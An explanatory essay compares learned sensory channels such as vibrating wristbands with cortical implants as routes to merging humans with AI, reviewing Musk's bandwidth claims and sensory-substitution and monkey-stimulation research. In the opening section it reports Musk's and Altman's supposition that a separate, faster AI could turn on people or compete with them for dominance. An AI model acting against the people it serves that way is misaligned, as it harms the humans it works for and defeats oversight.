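# Learned Sensory Channels or Brain Implants: Two Routes to Merging Humans with AI

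## What merging with AI means and how the two routes differ

Merging with AI is a proposal to join people to artificial intelligence so that very capable machines do not leave them behind or act against them. Most versions depend on a link between brain and computer that is faster than speech, typing and screens. Some supporters would route this link through existing parts of the body, such as the skin, ears, eyes and muscles, and rely on the brain to learn the new signals. Others hold that only devices inside the brain can carry enough information.

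The idea of merging with AI is older than current AI systems. In a 2005 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). The idea's best-known supporter today is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Regalado's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, Musk wanted a connection fast enough for society to keep pace with AI. In 2020 he wrote on Twitter that the company's mission statement was "If you can't beat em, join em".

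### Musk's bandwidth claim

Musk explained his reasoning at length in 2017, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He argued that phones and laptops already give people a digital layer on top of their biological ones, but people can communicate with it only slowly, by typing with their thumbs or speaking. In his view, if the link is slow, people and AI will be only weakly integrated, and the AI will carry on without waiting for them. The more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. With a fast enough link, it would no longer be separate. It would relate to the cortex, the part of the brain that plans and reasons, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older structures behind hunger, fear and desire. Billions of people with such links would then decide the future together, and no single owner of AI would have power over them.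 Musk said the link has to exist before digital superintelligence gets too far ahead.

The blog's author pointed out that a linked person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve everything, but said it was a step in the right direction.

He expected a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, and one that people without disabilities could use in eight to ten. The medical product took longer. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine, that Neuralink's first human recipient, a paralysed man from Arizona named Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in a clinical trial on 28 January 2024.

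By then Musk was putting numbers on the claim, measured in bits. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8; in general, picking one of N takes log₂ N bits. If every key on a 32-key keyboard is equally likely, each keystroke carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so someone who types two keys a second without mistakes sends 10 bits per second. Real text carries less per keystroke, because a reader can guess many of the letters in advance.

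In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk estimated that a person's average output over a whole day is less than one bit per second. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. This counts each token as one bit, which is too low. A person who speaks 15,000 words a day, at roughly 10 bits each, produces 150,000 bits, or about 1.7 per second. The correction barely affects his argument, because the gap he describes between human and AI communication speeds spans many powers of ten. He said that for an AI that communicates in terabits (trillions of bits) per second, dealing with a human would be like talking to a tree. He expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years.

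Musk made a more important point than the arithmetic when he conceded in that interview that compressing a thought into a few words may help people find what is essential in it, and that a faster channel would probably make them wordier.

Musk discussed the subject again on 23 September 2026, in an interview with CCTV Finance (2026), part of China's state broadcaster. He now put peak human output at about 100 bits per second, compared with trillions between computers. He estimated that human input is much higher, at one or a few megabits per second, because the eyes work much like a camera. He also repeated the tree comparison, according to National Business Daily's *Betting on Human Bandwidth for the Next 10 Years* (2026).

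These figures measure different things. Trillions of bits per second is an interface capacity, the amount of signal a device can record or deliver, whether or not the person can use it. The megabit through the eyes is also a capacity. Human output at 100 bits per second is closer to a used information rate, which counts only the bits that affect what a person perceives, decides or expresses in a task. Measurements of that rate tend to be nearer 10. Exchanging many bits doesn't necessarily mean using much information, since two computers that exchange a trillion bits may only be copying films. John Donoghue, one of the founding scientists of the BrainGate implant trials, told Regalado that the brain evolved to send and receive at its own speed, and that a podcast at four times normal speed doesn't work very well.

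A better link also can't close the gap. A machine that communicates at a trillion bits per second is ten billion times faster than a person at 100 bits per second. It would still be a million times faster than a person with the implant Musk hoped for, which would carry a megabit per second.

The claim has also softened. In 2017 the aim of merging was to become one with AI before it became dangerous. In 2026 Musk described a friendly AI held back by slow humans, and he told CCTV Finance that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines (alignment is the fit between what an AI does and what people want). Such technology would include a good wristband as well as a brain implant.

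### Three things called merging

The word "merge" covers three different relations between a person and a machine. In tool use, a person makes a request, gets a result and can put the device down. Search engines and chatbots are tools, however often someone uses them. In tight coupling, person and machine continuously correct each other with little delay and effort. A modest example is a car that nudges the wheel back towards the lane while the driver can feel the nudge and overrule it. Becoming one system goes further, because the person no longer experiences the machine's contributions as coming from outside, and the pair has one set of aims.

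Musk moves between all of these. When he says that people are already cyborgs because a day without their phones hurts, he is talking about tool use. His 2017 phrase "tight symbiosis" sounds like coupling, but he wanted an AI that would feel to its user like part of the self. Tim Urban of Wait But Why wrote that he grasped this idea one night and lost it the next day. Musk's safety argument depends on the idea, because an AI that is merely well connected to a person can still have aims of its own. More bandwidth provides tight coupling at most, just as two people on an excellent video call may still want different things.

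Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used the term more loosely in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones already direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it might continue through electrodes in the brain or through close friendships with chatbots. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant, and thought it better for everyone to be on one team whose members care about each other. This kind of merge unites the interests of humans and AI, and it could happen through an ordinary keyboard. However, his examples show influence running mostly from the machine to the person, which weakens the case for merging further.

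Altman's later statements vary. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar). On 1 May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. Taken literally, that remark describes tool use. The Nation (2026) contrasted it, with some scepticism, with the 2017 essay.

He also co-founded Merge Labs, which shares the essay's name, in a personal capacity. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported the company's $252 million raise in January. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* names OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence, with interfaces of much higher bandwidth than existing ones and AI that interprets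 the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. Despite the company's name, this is a plan for tight coupling. Some of the extra speed would come from the AI's guesses, because it would interpret what a person means before the computer receives it.

Vance uses "the Merge" in its strongest sense, the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and calls Arbaugh the closest thing there is to a cyborg. Arbaugh's implant picks up activity in the part of his brain that controls movement and lets him steer a cursor. This is a big improvement for a man who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but it connects him to a cursor, not to an artificial intelligence.

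### What a brain interface is made of

Nerve cells signal with impulses, brief electrical pulses that travel along a cell's fibre and usually trigger a chemical signal to the next cell. Impulses are much alike, but which cells fire, how often and when all vary. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is about two millimetres thick, and different areas of it handle vision, touch, movement and language. The neural code is the relation between patterns of nerve-cell activity and what they represent or cause, and neuroscientists can read only parts of it.

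An electrode is a small electrical contact that can pick up impulses from nearby nerve cells. Regalado, writing around 2021, described a system with about 100 electrodes in the brain of Dennis DeGray, a paralysed volunteer, and a Neuralink design with 1,024; each electrode usually records from one cell. A cortical interface is any device that records from the cortex or stimulates it directly.

The recordings need a decoder, a program that turns neural or muscle activity into text, speech or movement. Each day that DeGray uses his implant, he first imagines a few simple movements, such as drawing a circle, so the decoder can update its statistical map from each cell's firing to the movement. This matching doesn't require a theory of the brain. Flip Sabes, an early member of the Neuralink team, told the blog Wait But Why that reading signals out is an engineering problem, separate from the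 scientific problem of understanding how the brain produces them. The blog's author was less sure that a method that works for simple commands would also work for millions of signals at once.

Implants can also stimulate the brain. In microstimulation, electrodes deliver small electrical pulses to produce a sensation or another effect. Robert Chmielewski, another paralysed volunteer in Regalado's account, had implants that sent touch signals from a robot hand into his cortex. With a screen blocking his view, he could tell when a researcher swapped the ball in the hand for a stiffer one.

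Besides decoders and electrodes, merging with AI can draw on the brain's own plasticity, its capacity to change its activity and connections with experience. Plasticity lets a blind reader turn raised dots under a fingertip into words. Braille is a learned channel, one whose code the user's brain picks up through practice. It is also a peripheral channel, a path into or out of the nervous system through the ordinary senses or muscles. Sensory substitution devices also rely on plasticity to send information that normally comes through one sense through another, for instance by turning camera images into sound.

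### Where the interface sits and who learns the code

Arguments about the two routes usually conflate where the interface sits (at the senses and muscles, or in the cortex) with what learns the mapping between signals and meanings (the user's brain or a machine). Either location can be combined with either learner, so there are four kinds of device.

| Site of the interface | The brain learns the mapping | A machine learns the mapping |
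|---|---|---|
| Senses and muscles | Vibrating wristband | Muscle-reading wristband |
| Cortex | Arbitrary stimulation code that an animal learns | Speech implant |

A vibrating wristband for deaf people has a microphone, a few small motors, and software that turns different sounds into different patterns of vibration on the skin. The wearer learns through use which pattern goes with a doorbell and which with a voice. The wearer of a muscle-reading wristband has much less to learn. Electrodes on the skin pick up electrical activity in the forearm muscles, and a decoder that engineers trained on recordings from many people turns a pinch of the fingers into a click.

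The brain can also do the learning when the interface is in the cortex. Experimenters can make up a stimulation code and reward an animal for acting on it. For example, pulses at one electrode can mean that a target is on the left, and pulses at another that it is on the right. The code need not imitate any natural pattern of activity. The animal has to learn what the pulses mean, much as a person learns Braille.

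With a speech implant, the machine has to do the learning. The user tries to speak, electrodes record the brain activity that goes with the attempt, and the decoder learns which activity belongs to which sounds or words. Zarhin (2026), in *Musk's Chip Gave an ALS Patient Back His Voice*, an article for the Israeli outlet ynet, discusses a Neuralink video with millions of views. It shows a man who has lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, talking to his wife in a reconstruction of his own voice. Zarhin points out that university laboratories have been turning brain activity into speech for years, and that one patient in California has used the technology at home for more than two years. He thinks judging such implants takes years and can't be done from a video.

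Often the brain and the decoder both learn. DeGray had five years of practice with a system that also kept adjusting to him. The devices in the table that depend on the brain's learning send information to the user, while those that depend on a decoder carry it from the user. This pattern is common but not necessary, since touch typing is an output code that the brain learns. The direction matters for Musk's argument because his complaint is mainly about slow output. A vibrating wristband doesn't speed up output, however well the wearer learns its patterns, but one that reads muscle signals might.

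The vibrating wristband and the speech implant differ in both the site and the learner, so comparing them can't show which of the two made the difference. If people learn to recognise sounds through the wrist, that is evidence of plasticity, which would also help someone with electrodes in the cortex. If a decoder recovers speech from the cortex of a person who can't talk, that shows the cortex holds a usable signal, but not that someone who can talk would gain from surgery. Jaimie Henderson, the Stanford neurosurgeon who put in DeGray's implants, told Regalado that the risk of infection was 3% to 5% and that it was unclear what able-bodied people would get from any current system.

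Advocates of learned peripheral channels argue that the brain can learn to use almost any informative signal, so people can couple themselves closely to AI through the skin, ears, eyes and muscles, without surgery. Those who favor cortical interfaces think the senses and muscles are too slow and carry too little information for this, and that a person can keep up with AI only through a device that reads from and writes to the brain directly.

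## The argument that the brain can learn any informative signal

*Vision substitution by tactile image projection*, published in Nature in 1969 by Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues, described a machine that let blind people recognise objects through the skin of their backs. The paper presented it as a practical aid and as a way to study how the nervous system handles incoming signals. The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 small vibrating tips in a 20 × 20 grid, 12 millimetres apart. Users aimed and zoomed a television camera on a tripod, and wherever its picture was bright, the matching tip vibrated. Six blind people trained extensively on the machine, according to the extracts from the paper in *A vision substitution system*. With enough experience, they reported that the sensations seemed to come from in front of the camera and no longer from their backs.

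### Eagleman's argument

The Stanford neuroscientist David Eagleman has used results like these to make a general argument for learned channels. He also has a commercial interest in that argument. His laboratory built a vest that converted sound into vibration, and he spun the project off into a company, Neosensory, which shrank the vest to a wristband for people with hearing loss.

He made the argument in two long interviews in 2020, FUTURES Podcast's *Rewiring the Brain w/ David Eagleman* and Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Eagleman*. A more formal version came from Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*; Perrotta also worked for Neosensory. The argument has four steps:

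1. The cortex receives only nerve impulses. It has no direct contact with light, sound or pressure.
2. The brain can find the structure in any stream of impulses that correlates with something the person can act on or check.
3. An engineer who wants to send information to the brain therefore doesn't need to know the neural code. A consistent signal is enough, because the user's brain will learn it.
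4. The skin, ears and eyes already send impulses to the brain, so a device worn on the body can supply new kinds of data without surgery.

Eagleman supports this with the example of infants, who he says have to learn to hear. A baby bangs on the bars of its cot, and its brain receives the sight of the movement along with a burst of impulses from the ears. After many repetitions, the brain links the two. A deaf adult who sees a dog's mouth move while a wristband buzzes is in much the same position. Eagleman also makes an evolutionary argument, which he calls the potato head theory after the toy with plug-in eyes and ears. Some animals sense infrared, electric fields or the Earth's magnetic field. He doubts that evolution had to reinvent the principles of the brain for each of these organs, and thinks a general-purpose brain learned to use whatever was attached to it.

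He accepts implants for treating Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or stubborn depression because, he told FUTURES Podcast, doctors have to reach the brain itself. His objection is to implants for healthy people. Neurosurgeons won't risk infection and death to save someone from typing with their thumbs, and he expected Neuralink's technology to remain clinical for "probably our lifetimes". A wristband costing a few hundred dollars could do much of what people want from an implant. He also doubted the business case, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that it wasn't clear how many people would have surgery to text 20% faster.

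This judgement weighs benefits against drawbacks. If an implant made a healthy person ten times faster, the four steps would not be a reason to refuse it.

### How people learn a code

The host of FUTURES Podcast described these devices as "plug and wait" rather than plug and play, and Eagleman agreed. To learn the signal, users need a fixed mapping, feedback on their guesses, control over the sensor, and plenty of repetition.

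*Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* (Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of mapping matters by converting simple black-and-white images into sounds for 60 sighted adults. Some participants heard height as pitch and left-right position as time, while others heard the two axes swapped. A control group heard an arbitrary tone for each image, so they could memorise the pairs but had no rule to learn.

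Training took less than half an hour and covered half of the 39 images. Participants then heard the sounds for all 39 and picked each image from five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. All three groups beat chance on the images they had trained on, but only the people who had learned a rule beat it on new images. The standard mapping scored about nine percentage points higher than the swapped one, a difference that could be due to chance. Kucinkas and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the same swap makes sounds harder for untrained listeners to interpret, so a little practice may make up for an unintuitive rule, though not for the lack of a rule. These conclusions are tentative because training was so short and average accuracy was only 30% on new images, against 60% on familiar ones.

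The best evidence on feedback and control comes from experiments with the dental chair. In *Seeing with the skin* (1970), White, Saunders and colleagues asked people to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no correction, participants were still close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got everything right in their third block of 18 trials and answered within a second.

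People also described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a signal to the outside world when it changes in step with their own movements. Experienced users needed little camera movement for easy tasks. Six blind people judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal while hardly moving the camera, and six sighted people made the same judgements from the same coarse picture on a screen. Together, the two groups made one mistake in 480 trials. But the blind users all needed to scan with the camera to tell which edge of a tilted board was farther away.

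Repetition produced the largest gains in speed. A beginner could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, such as a telephone or a coffee cup, but by its fifth appearance users often needed less than 10 seconds. Users also identified new objects faster as they learned more of them, so they were learning something general about the code as well as memorising individual patterns.

Eagleman wears the wristband and finds it mostly redundant. He can already hear the sounds it turns into vibrations, so the vibrations don't surprise him, and he thinks brains change in response to surprise. Psychologists call this failure to learn from a redundant signal "blocking". When he connected the wristband to an infrared sensor, the signal was new to him, and on the first night he followed it to a hidden night-vision camera. A healthy person who wants a closer link to an AI system would therefore probably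 learn little from a wristband that repeats what is already on the screen. It would have to carry something they weren't getting through their eyes and ears.

### Recognising sounds through the wrist

In *Deciphering sounds through patterns of vibration on the skin* (2021), Perrotta, Asgeirsdottir and Eagleman tested the wristband on people who were deaf or hard of hearing. The wristband's four motors vibrate according to the sound levels in different frequency bands. In each trial, the participant felt one everyday sound as a pattern of vibrations and chose which of three sounds it was, so a guess would be right a third of the time. The experimenters drew the three options at random from a list of 14. Eagleman and Perrotta report that scores improved with time.

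A person can do well on this test while feeling very little. Suppose that seven of the 14 sounds were steady, like a running tap, and seven came in bursts, like barking, and that a wearer could feel only that difference and otherwise guessed. In 27% of trials, neither of the two wrong options would share the right one's rhythm, and the wearer would always be correct. In 54%, one wrong option would share it, and the wearer would be correct half the time. In the other 19%, both would share it, and the wearer would be correct a third of the time. The overall score would be 27% + 27% + 6% = 60%. That score would show that the wristband delivers usable information, but the wearer might still be unable to tell a doorbell from a dog. At home the wearer would have no shortlist of three, although the setting often rules out some sounds.

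Neosensory's users describe an experience that the test can't measure. According to Eagleman, people begin by working out what each vibration means, and after weeks or months they simply hear a dog, for example. One user said after six months, "I perceive the sound in my head". Eagleman and Perrotta present this report as interesting but unverifiable.

A follow-up study, *Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss* (2024), tested the wristband in daily life. People with high-frequency hearing loss wore a version that turned high-pitched speech sounds into vibrations. They rated their understanding of conversation as better after one week, and their ratings improved more slowly over the rest of the six-week study. By the end, 14 of 16 participants said they had difficulty with speech less than half the time. The participants knew they were wearing a new device when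 they gave these ratings. Those who began with the most difficulty improved the most, which could also happen if some of them had answered the first questionnaire during an unusually bad week.

Better devices may do more. Laboratory studies have found that vibration can help people follow speech, including in background noise, and that it also helps cochlear implant users. However, *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception*, published in November 2025, notes that nobody has yet developed a vibrating hearing aid with proven benefits in real-world settings. More than half a century after the dental chair, this is a poor record for a channel that the brain is supposed to learn almost automatically. The hardware is part of the explanation, because small motors could produce only a limited range of vibrations and wearable devices passed on little detail about the frequencies in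 a sound.

### What reading, Braille and Morse show

Reading is the most successful learned channel. Eagleman uses it as a comparison, because a practised reader gets the meaning directly from the page but sees only squiggles in an unfamiliar script. *How well do you see what you hear?* notes that some researchers count print as sensory substitution, since the eyes take in what the ears normally would. Braille conveys the same information through the fingertips. Both replace only the part of a sense that deals with language.

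People can receive Morse code by ear, by eye or by touch, and they have learned a faster code through the skin. The psychologist Frank Geldard designed it for five vibrators on the chest, each with three intensities and three durations, which gives 45 possible signals. White and colleagues report that after a few hours of training, people could receive it about twice as fast as proficient operators receive Morse.

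The Tadoma method is an even more impressive example, and it needs no electronics. A person who is both deaf and blind places a hand on a speaker's face, with the thumb on the lips and the fingers across the cheek and neck. Thousands of children learned the method. Eagleman and Perrotta, relying on a 1945 account, say the children came to understand language almost as well as hearing people.

These codes show that people can become fluent in an artificial signal and stop noticing it. With reading, this may be possible because a child usually speaks the language already and spends years with teachers who know the right answers. The letters are a new way to reach words the child knows. A stream of data from a drone or a computer network doesn't encode a language its users already know, so they have to learn what the signals are about as well as how to decode them.

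In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) built a theory on this comparison. They reject the idea that people who use these devices see with their skin or ears. They argue that a sensory substitution device adds a route to objects the person could already recognise by touch or hearing, just as reading adds a route from print to meanings the person could already reach through speech. Practice makes the new route more automatic, but it still depends on the old one. Results from the dental chair offer some support for this, because blind participants who had never learned the shapes of letters had to handle cut-out ones before they could recognise them through their backs.

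Deroy and Auvray's main evidence is that users of devices such as a display that draws camera images on the tongue were slower and less accurate than people using an ordinary sense, and had to make more effort. They cite an estimate that people can become reasonably skilled with the tongue display after about eight hours of training, but nobody had shown that users of such devices could follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. Deroy and Auvray think these limits may be inherent in learning a translation code, in which case better hardware wouldn't remove them.

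Eagleman makes the comparison with reading himself, so the remaining dispute is whether the user ever gains a new sense. He cites a belt that always vibrates on the side facing north. One wearer had to concentrate on it for two weeks, but after that knew without thinking which way home was. Still, Eagleman and Perrotta concede that researchers have to investigate, for each new device, whether users gain a new sense or just interpret what they feel on the skin.

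The answer hardly matters for people who want to keep up with AI. Deroy and Auvray's doubts about speed and effort matter more, because tight coupling requires a channel that is fast and takes little effort. But reading also counts against their pessimism. Skilled readers take in text faster than most people talk, and with little effort, so a translation code doesn't have to stay slow. Eight hours of practice with a tongue display is too short to show what years of daily use would do. Still, a new channel that worked as well as reading would only match one that people already use with chatbots every day.

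### Which signals the brain can learn

Nerve impulses are much alike, as Eagleman says, but the brain treats them differently depending on where they arrive. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a newborn brain isn't a blank slate, and that fibres from the eyes and ears grow towards particular areas of the cortex. A wristband works because the skin's nerves already lead to parts of the brain that can use their signals.

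He often describes the brain's response to blindness as a conquest, in which touch and hearing take over the visual cortex much as rival powers took France's territory in North America. He adds that this begins quickly. When researchers blindfold sighted people, sounds and touches start to produce activity in their visual cortex within about an hour.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that no such takeover happens. They agree that experience strengthens and weakens connections in the brain, but deny that it gives an area of cortex a new function. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input or produces a new kind of output, and also performs a computation that it doesn't normally perform. Both changes must affect behaviour. The blindfold result fits their view fairly well, because an hour is too short for the brain to grow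 new long-distance connections, so the connections were probably there already.

The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is a series of experiments in which researchers rerouted fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes into the pathway for hearing. As the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex developed patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. The ferrets learned to respond to lights through the new pathway, and largely lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. But they only had to detect a light, Makin and Krakauer point out, which doesn't require cells tuned to angles. The auditory cortex could have applied the same basic operation it normally uses to detect sounds.

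Eagleman could stop talking about conquest and keep most of his argument. It depends on the brain being able to find structure in unfamiliar input, and Makin and Krakauer allow for this. They think most of the cortex can already respond to more than one sense, and that practice can strengthen general abilities that work on any kind of input. Eagleman says something similar when he calls the cortex a one-trick pony.

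But if practice only builds on abilities that people already have, they should find some signals, such as positions, rhythms and movements, much easier than others. In an unpublished trial that Eagleman and Perrotta describe, a blind man wore a vest that vibrated to show where people and obstacles were and which way to go. He could use it immediately. Because the vest's code already matched the layout of his body, his success isn't evidence that brains can learn arbitrary codes.

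Makin and Krakauer's view also weakens an argument from brain scans. A wrist-worn device that converts sound to touch produced activity in areas for hearing as well as areas for touch. Eagleman and Perrotta take this as a sign that the brain was using its auditory system to process the signal. But if those areas respond to touch in most people anyway, the scans are weak evidence that the wearer was hearing.

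Age also limits what the brain can learn. Eagleman told FUTURES Podcast that a child who misses the early years for learning language can't catch up later through a wristband. But he thinks the brain areas for touch and movement stay adaptable longer than the visual cortex, because people's bodies keep changing while the visual world stays much the same. If he is right, the skin is a sensible place to send new signals to an adult.

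The words "act on or check" in the second step of his argument also rule out more than he seems to allow. He suggests that people could develop a new sense for a drone, the stock market or Twitter. A pilot who feels a drone tilt can correct it and feel the result at once. Someone who feels the stock market through their wrist can't control it, and may wait months to learn whether a pattern meant anything. They might learn to notice that prices were falling, which a screen could also show, but would struggle to learn anything subtler.

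### Learned signals and shared thoughts

Bill Benzon, in *Direct brain-to-brain communication, redux* (2026), accepts that brains can learn new signals but argues that this doesn't make it possible to send thoughts directly from one brain to another, as Musk and some neuroscientists have proposed. Someone learning to move a cursor with an implant can see where it goes and try again, but someone receiving raw activity from another person's brain has nothing to try and no way to tell whether they have understood it. The sender and receiver also have no agreed goal that would make one interpretation right and another wrong.

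Benzon also worries that people couldn't tell impulses from someone else's cortex apart from their own brain activity. When people move, their brains keep track of the movement commands, which helps them distinguish the effects of their own actions from events in the world. Nothing comparable would mark impulses from another cortex as foreign. A wristband avoids this problem because wearers know its vibrations come from the device.

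Benzon's case against learning is too strong. Suppose two linked people are given a shared task in which one can see which of two doors hides a prize, the other has to choose a door, and both see the result. They would have feedback and a standard of success, so they could probably work out a signal for "left". But that signal would be a word in a small shared language. Neither person would have received the other's thought as the other experienced it, which was Benzon's main point. He thinks that meaning comes from using signals with other people and in the world, so a faster connection can't deliver it ready-made.

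A direct link to an AI system would have the same limitation. The user would still have to learn a code, and could learn it only where they could check the AI's signals against what actually happened.

### Whether a wearable device is enough

Cochlear implants are the best evidence that engineers don't need to reproduce the neural code. They stimulate the inner ear through a strip of electrodes, and their signals differ from those of a healthy ear. Eagleman recalls that many people expected them to fail for this reason. Hundreds of thousands of people now use them, because their brains learned to interpret the unfamiliar signals.

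An engineer still has to know which parts of a signal matter. Eagleman and Perrotta estimate that several thousand motors would be needed to send as much information through the skin as the cochlea handles, too many to fit on a person. They instead compress the sound so that a few motors are enough. This shifts part of the work from the brain to the software, and plasticity cannot recover distinctions that the software removes before the wearer feels anything.

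The skin can also be slower than the eyes when both get the same picture. White and colleagues asked blind users of the dental chair which way a checkerboard was tilted, and asked the same of sighted people who watched the 400-point image on a screen. The blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for the sighted people. Much of the delay probably came from the two wheels that users had to turn to move the camera. Outdoors, users had a bigger problem. The amount of data easily overloaded them, according to *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*.

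The skin's main advantage is that people aren't using most of it. Eagleman and Perrotta acknowledge that sight or hearing might carry more, but people need those senses for other things. *Enhancing grasping ability with vibrational guidance*, a November 2025 study, compared a vibrating bracelet with spoken instructions for guiding blind and partially sighted people as they reached for objects. The bracelet was slower, and accounted for 26 of the 38 attempts that took more than ten seconds, but it left users free to listen to their surroundings. A few simple signals on the wrist could similarly help someone working with an AI system, for instance by warning that an answer is uncertain while the person reads it.

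All of this concerns input, but Musk's main complaint is about output. Eagleman thinks people can learn new outputs just as readily. In one virtual-reality game, players tilt their hand controllers to move a third arm that grows out of the chest, and they get fairly good at it in about three minutes. However, they still control the arm with their two hands, so they are learning a new use for movements they could already make.

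The argument's last step is therefore its weakest. Plasticity also helps people with implants, and two of Eagleman's own examples depend on surgery: cochlear implants, and rats that learned to use infrared light after researchers connected a detector directly to their cortex.

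## Learning to use an interface placed in the cortex

In 1969, the year Bach-y-Rita described his dental chair, the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz showed in *Operant Conditioning of Cortical Unit Activity* that monkeys could learn to control single cells in their own brains. He recorded from one cell in the part of the cortex that controls movement, and gave the monkey a food pellet when the cell fired at a high rate. Usually the monkey could also hear or see a signal that changed with the cell's firing rate. After several training sessions, monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly found cell by 50 to 500 percent, for example from 10 times a second to between 15 and 60.

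The monkeys did not know what the cell normally did. They needed a signal they could check and a reason to change it, and Eagleman's argument about the skin relies on much the same conditions. *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* reports that a monkey later learned to control two cells separately, and that researchers have since found similar control in the prefrontal and visual cortex and in human brain areas involved in memory.

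Still, one cell whose rate goes up and down is about as expressive as a dimmer switch.

### Teaching monkeys an invented code

In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) tested a richer signal, this time sent into the brain. Their experiment is one of the best demonstrations that a brain can learn an invented code. Philip Sabes, who ran the laboratory, later co-founded Neuralink, which builds brain implants.

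Two monkeys had to reach for targets without seeing the targets or their own arms. They first learned to do this with a display of about 600 moving dots. The dots drifted in the direction the hand had to go and moved faster when the target was farther away. The researchers could make the display less helpful by having only some of the dots move together while the rest moved at random.

The researchers then added microstimulation through eight electrodes in the area of cortex that handles touch. Each electrode stood for one direction, and the directions were spaced 45 degrees apart. An electrode pulsed fastest when the target lay in its direction, and more slowly the farther the target was to either side. The overall pulse rate showed the distance. The researchers assigned the directions without regard to what the nearby cells normally responded to, so the code didn't imitate a natural signal.

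The monkeys received the dots and the pulses together while the researchers gradually made the dots less reliable. One monkey needed about 20,000 of these trials, and the other about 40,000, before the pulses clearly improved their reaching. Even then, neither would start to move when given only the pulses. The researchers had to show a target and slowly fade it out, and they also temporarily tripled the target's radius.

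Eventually, both monkeys could reach the targets using only the pulses. The direction of the target accounted for 90% of the variation in the direction of one monkey's first movement, and 95% for the other. They judged distance less well, with figures between 11% and 49%, depending on the monkey and the part of the workspace. Overall, they did about as well with the pulses as with a poor visual display in which only 15% to 25% of the dots moved together. Their later corrections also followed the changing signal, so they weren't just memorising the target's position before they set off.

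The monkeys also combined the pulses with vision in nearly the best possible way. When two cues are both unreliable, the best estimate weights each in inverse proportion to its variance (a measure of how widely its errors spread). If the variance is *v* for vision and *s* for stimulation, vision should get a weight of *s*/(*v* + *s*), and the variance of the combined estimate is *vs*/(*v* + *s*). For example, if *v* is 100 and *s* is 300, vision gets three quarters of the weight and the combined variance is 75, lower than for either cue alone. The monkeys came close to this prediction when the dots were about as reliable as in training, and somewhat less close otherwise.

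People already combine sight and touch this way. Risso, Valle and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information*, reported the same result in one person who received feedback through electrodes in a nerve rather than in the cortex.

Sabes's explanation resembles Eagleman's story of the baby banging on its cot. Sabes told Farley (2014), in *Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs within Reach*, that brains look for things that change together and take this as a clue that they belong together. A new signal can therefore gain meaning by changing in step with a familiar one. The experiment supports this account, because the pulses began to improve the monkeys' reaching before the monkeys could reach using the pulses alone. But Dadarlat and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary learning from rewards may have contributed.

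The drawback is slow training. The monkeys needed several months to learn the code, even though it carried only a direction and a distance, according to *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm*. Part of the delay was probably due to the difficulty of explaining the task to a monkey, whereas a person could have been told that the pulses pointed to a target.

Detecting stimulation is much easier than learning what it means. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, animals can notice a single electrical pulse and remain sensitive to stimulation for years. Yet most experiments on artificial sensation require training.

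Imitating the brain's natural code hasn't worked reliably. The laboratory behind the *Area 2* paper stimulated electrodes near cells whose preferred directions it knew, while a device bumped the monkey's arm. In one monkey, this shifted the perceived direction of the bump towards the direction those cells preferred, but the laboratory couldn't repeat the result in other monkeys. Dadarlat and colleagues expect the best medical devices to combine imitation with learning, because a code that completely ignores the brain's natural organisation will be harder to use at first and may limit how much the user can learn.

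### Why some patterns are easier to learn

Researchers know more about the limits on output, where the user has to produce brain activity that a decoder can use. These limits arise because neurons are connected, so they can't all change their activity independently.

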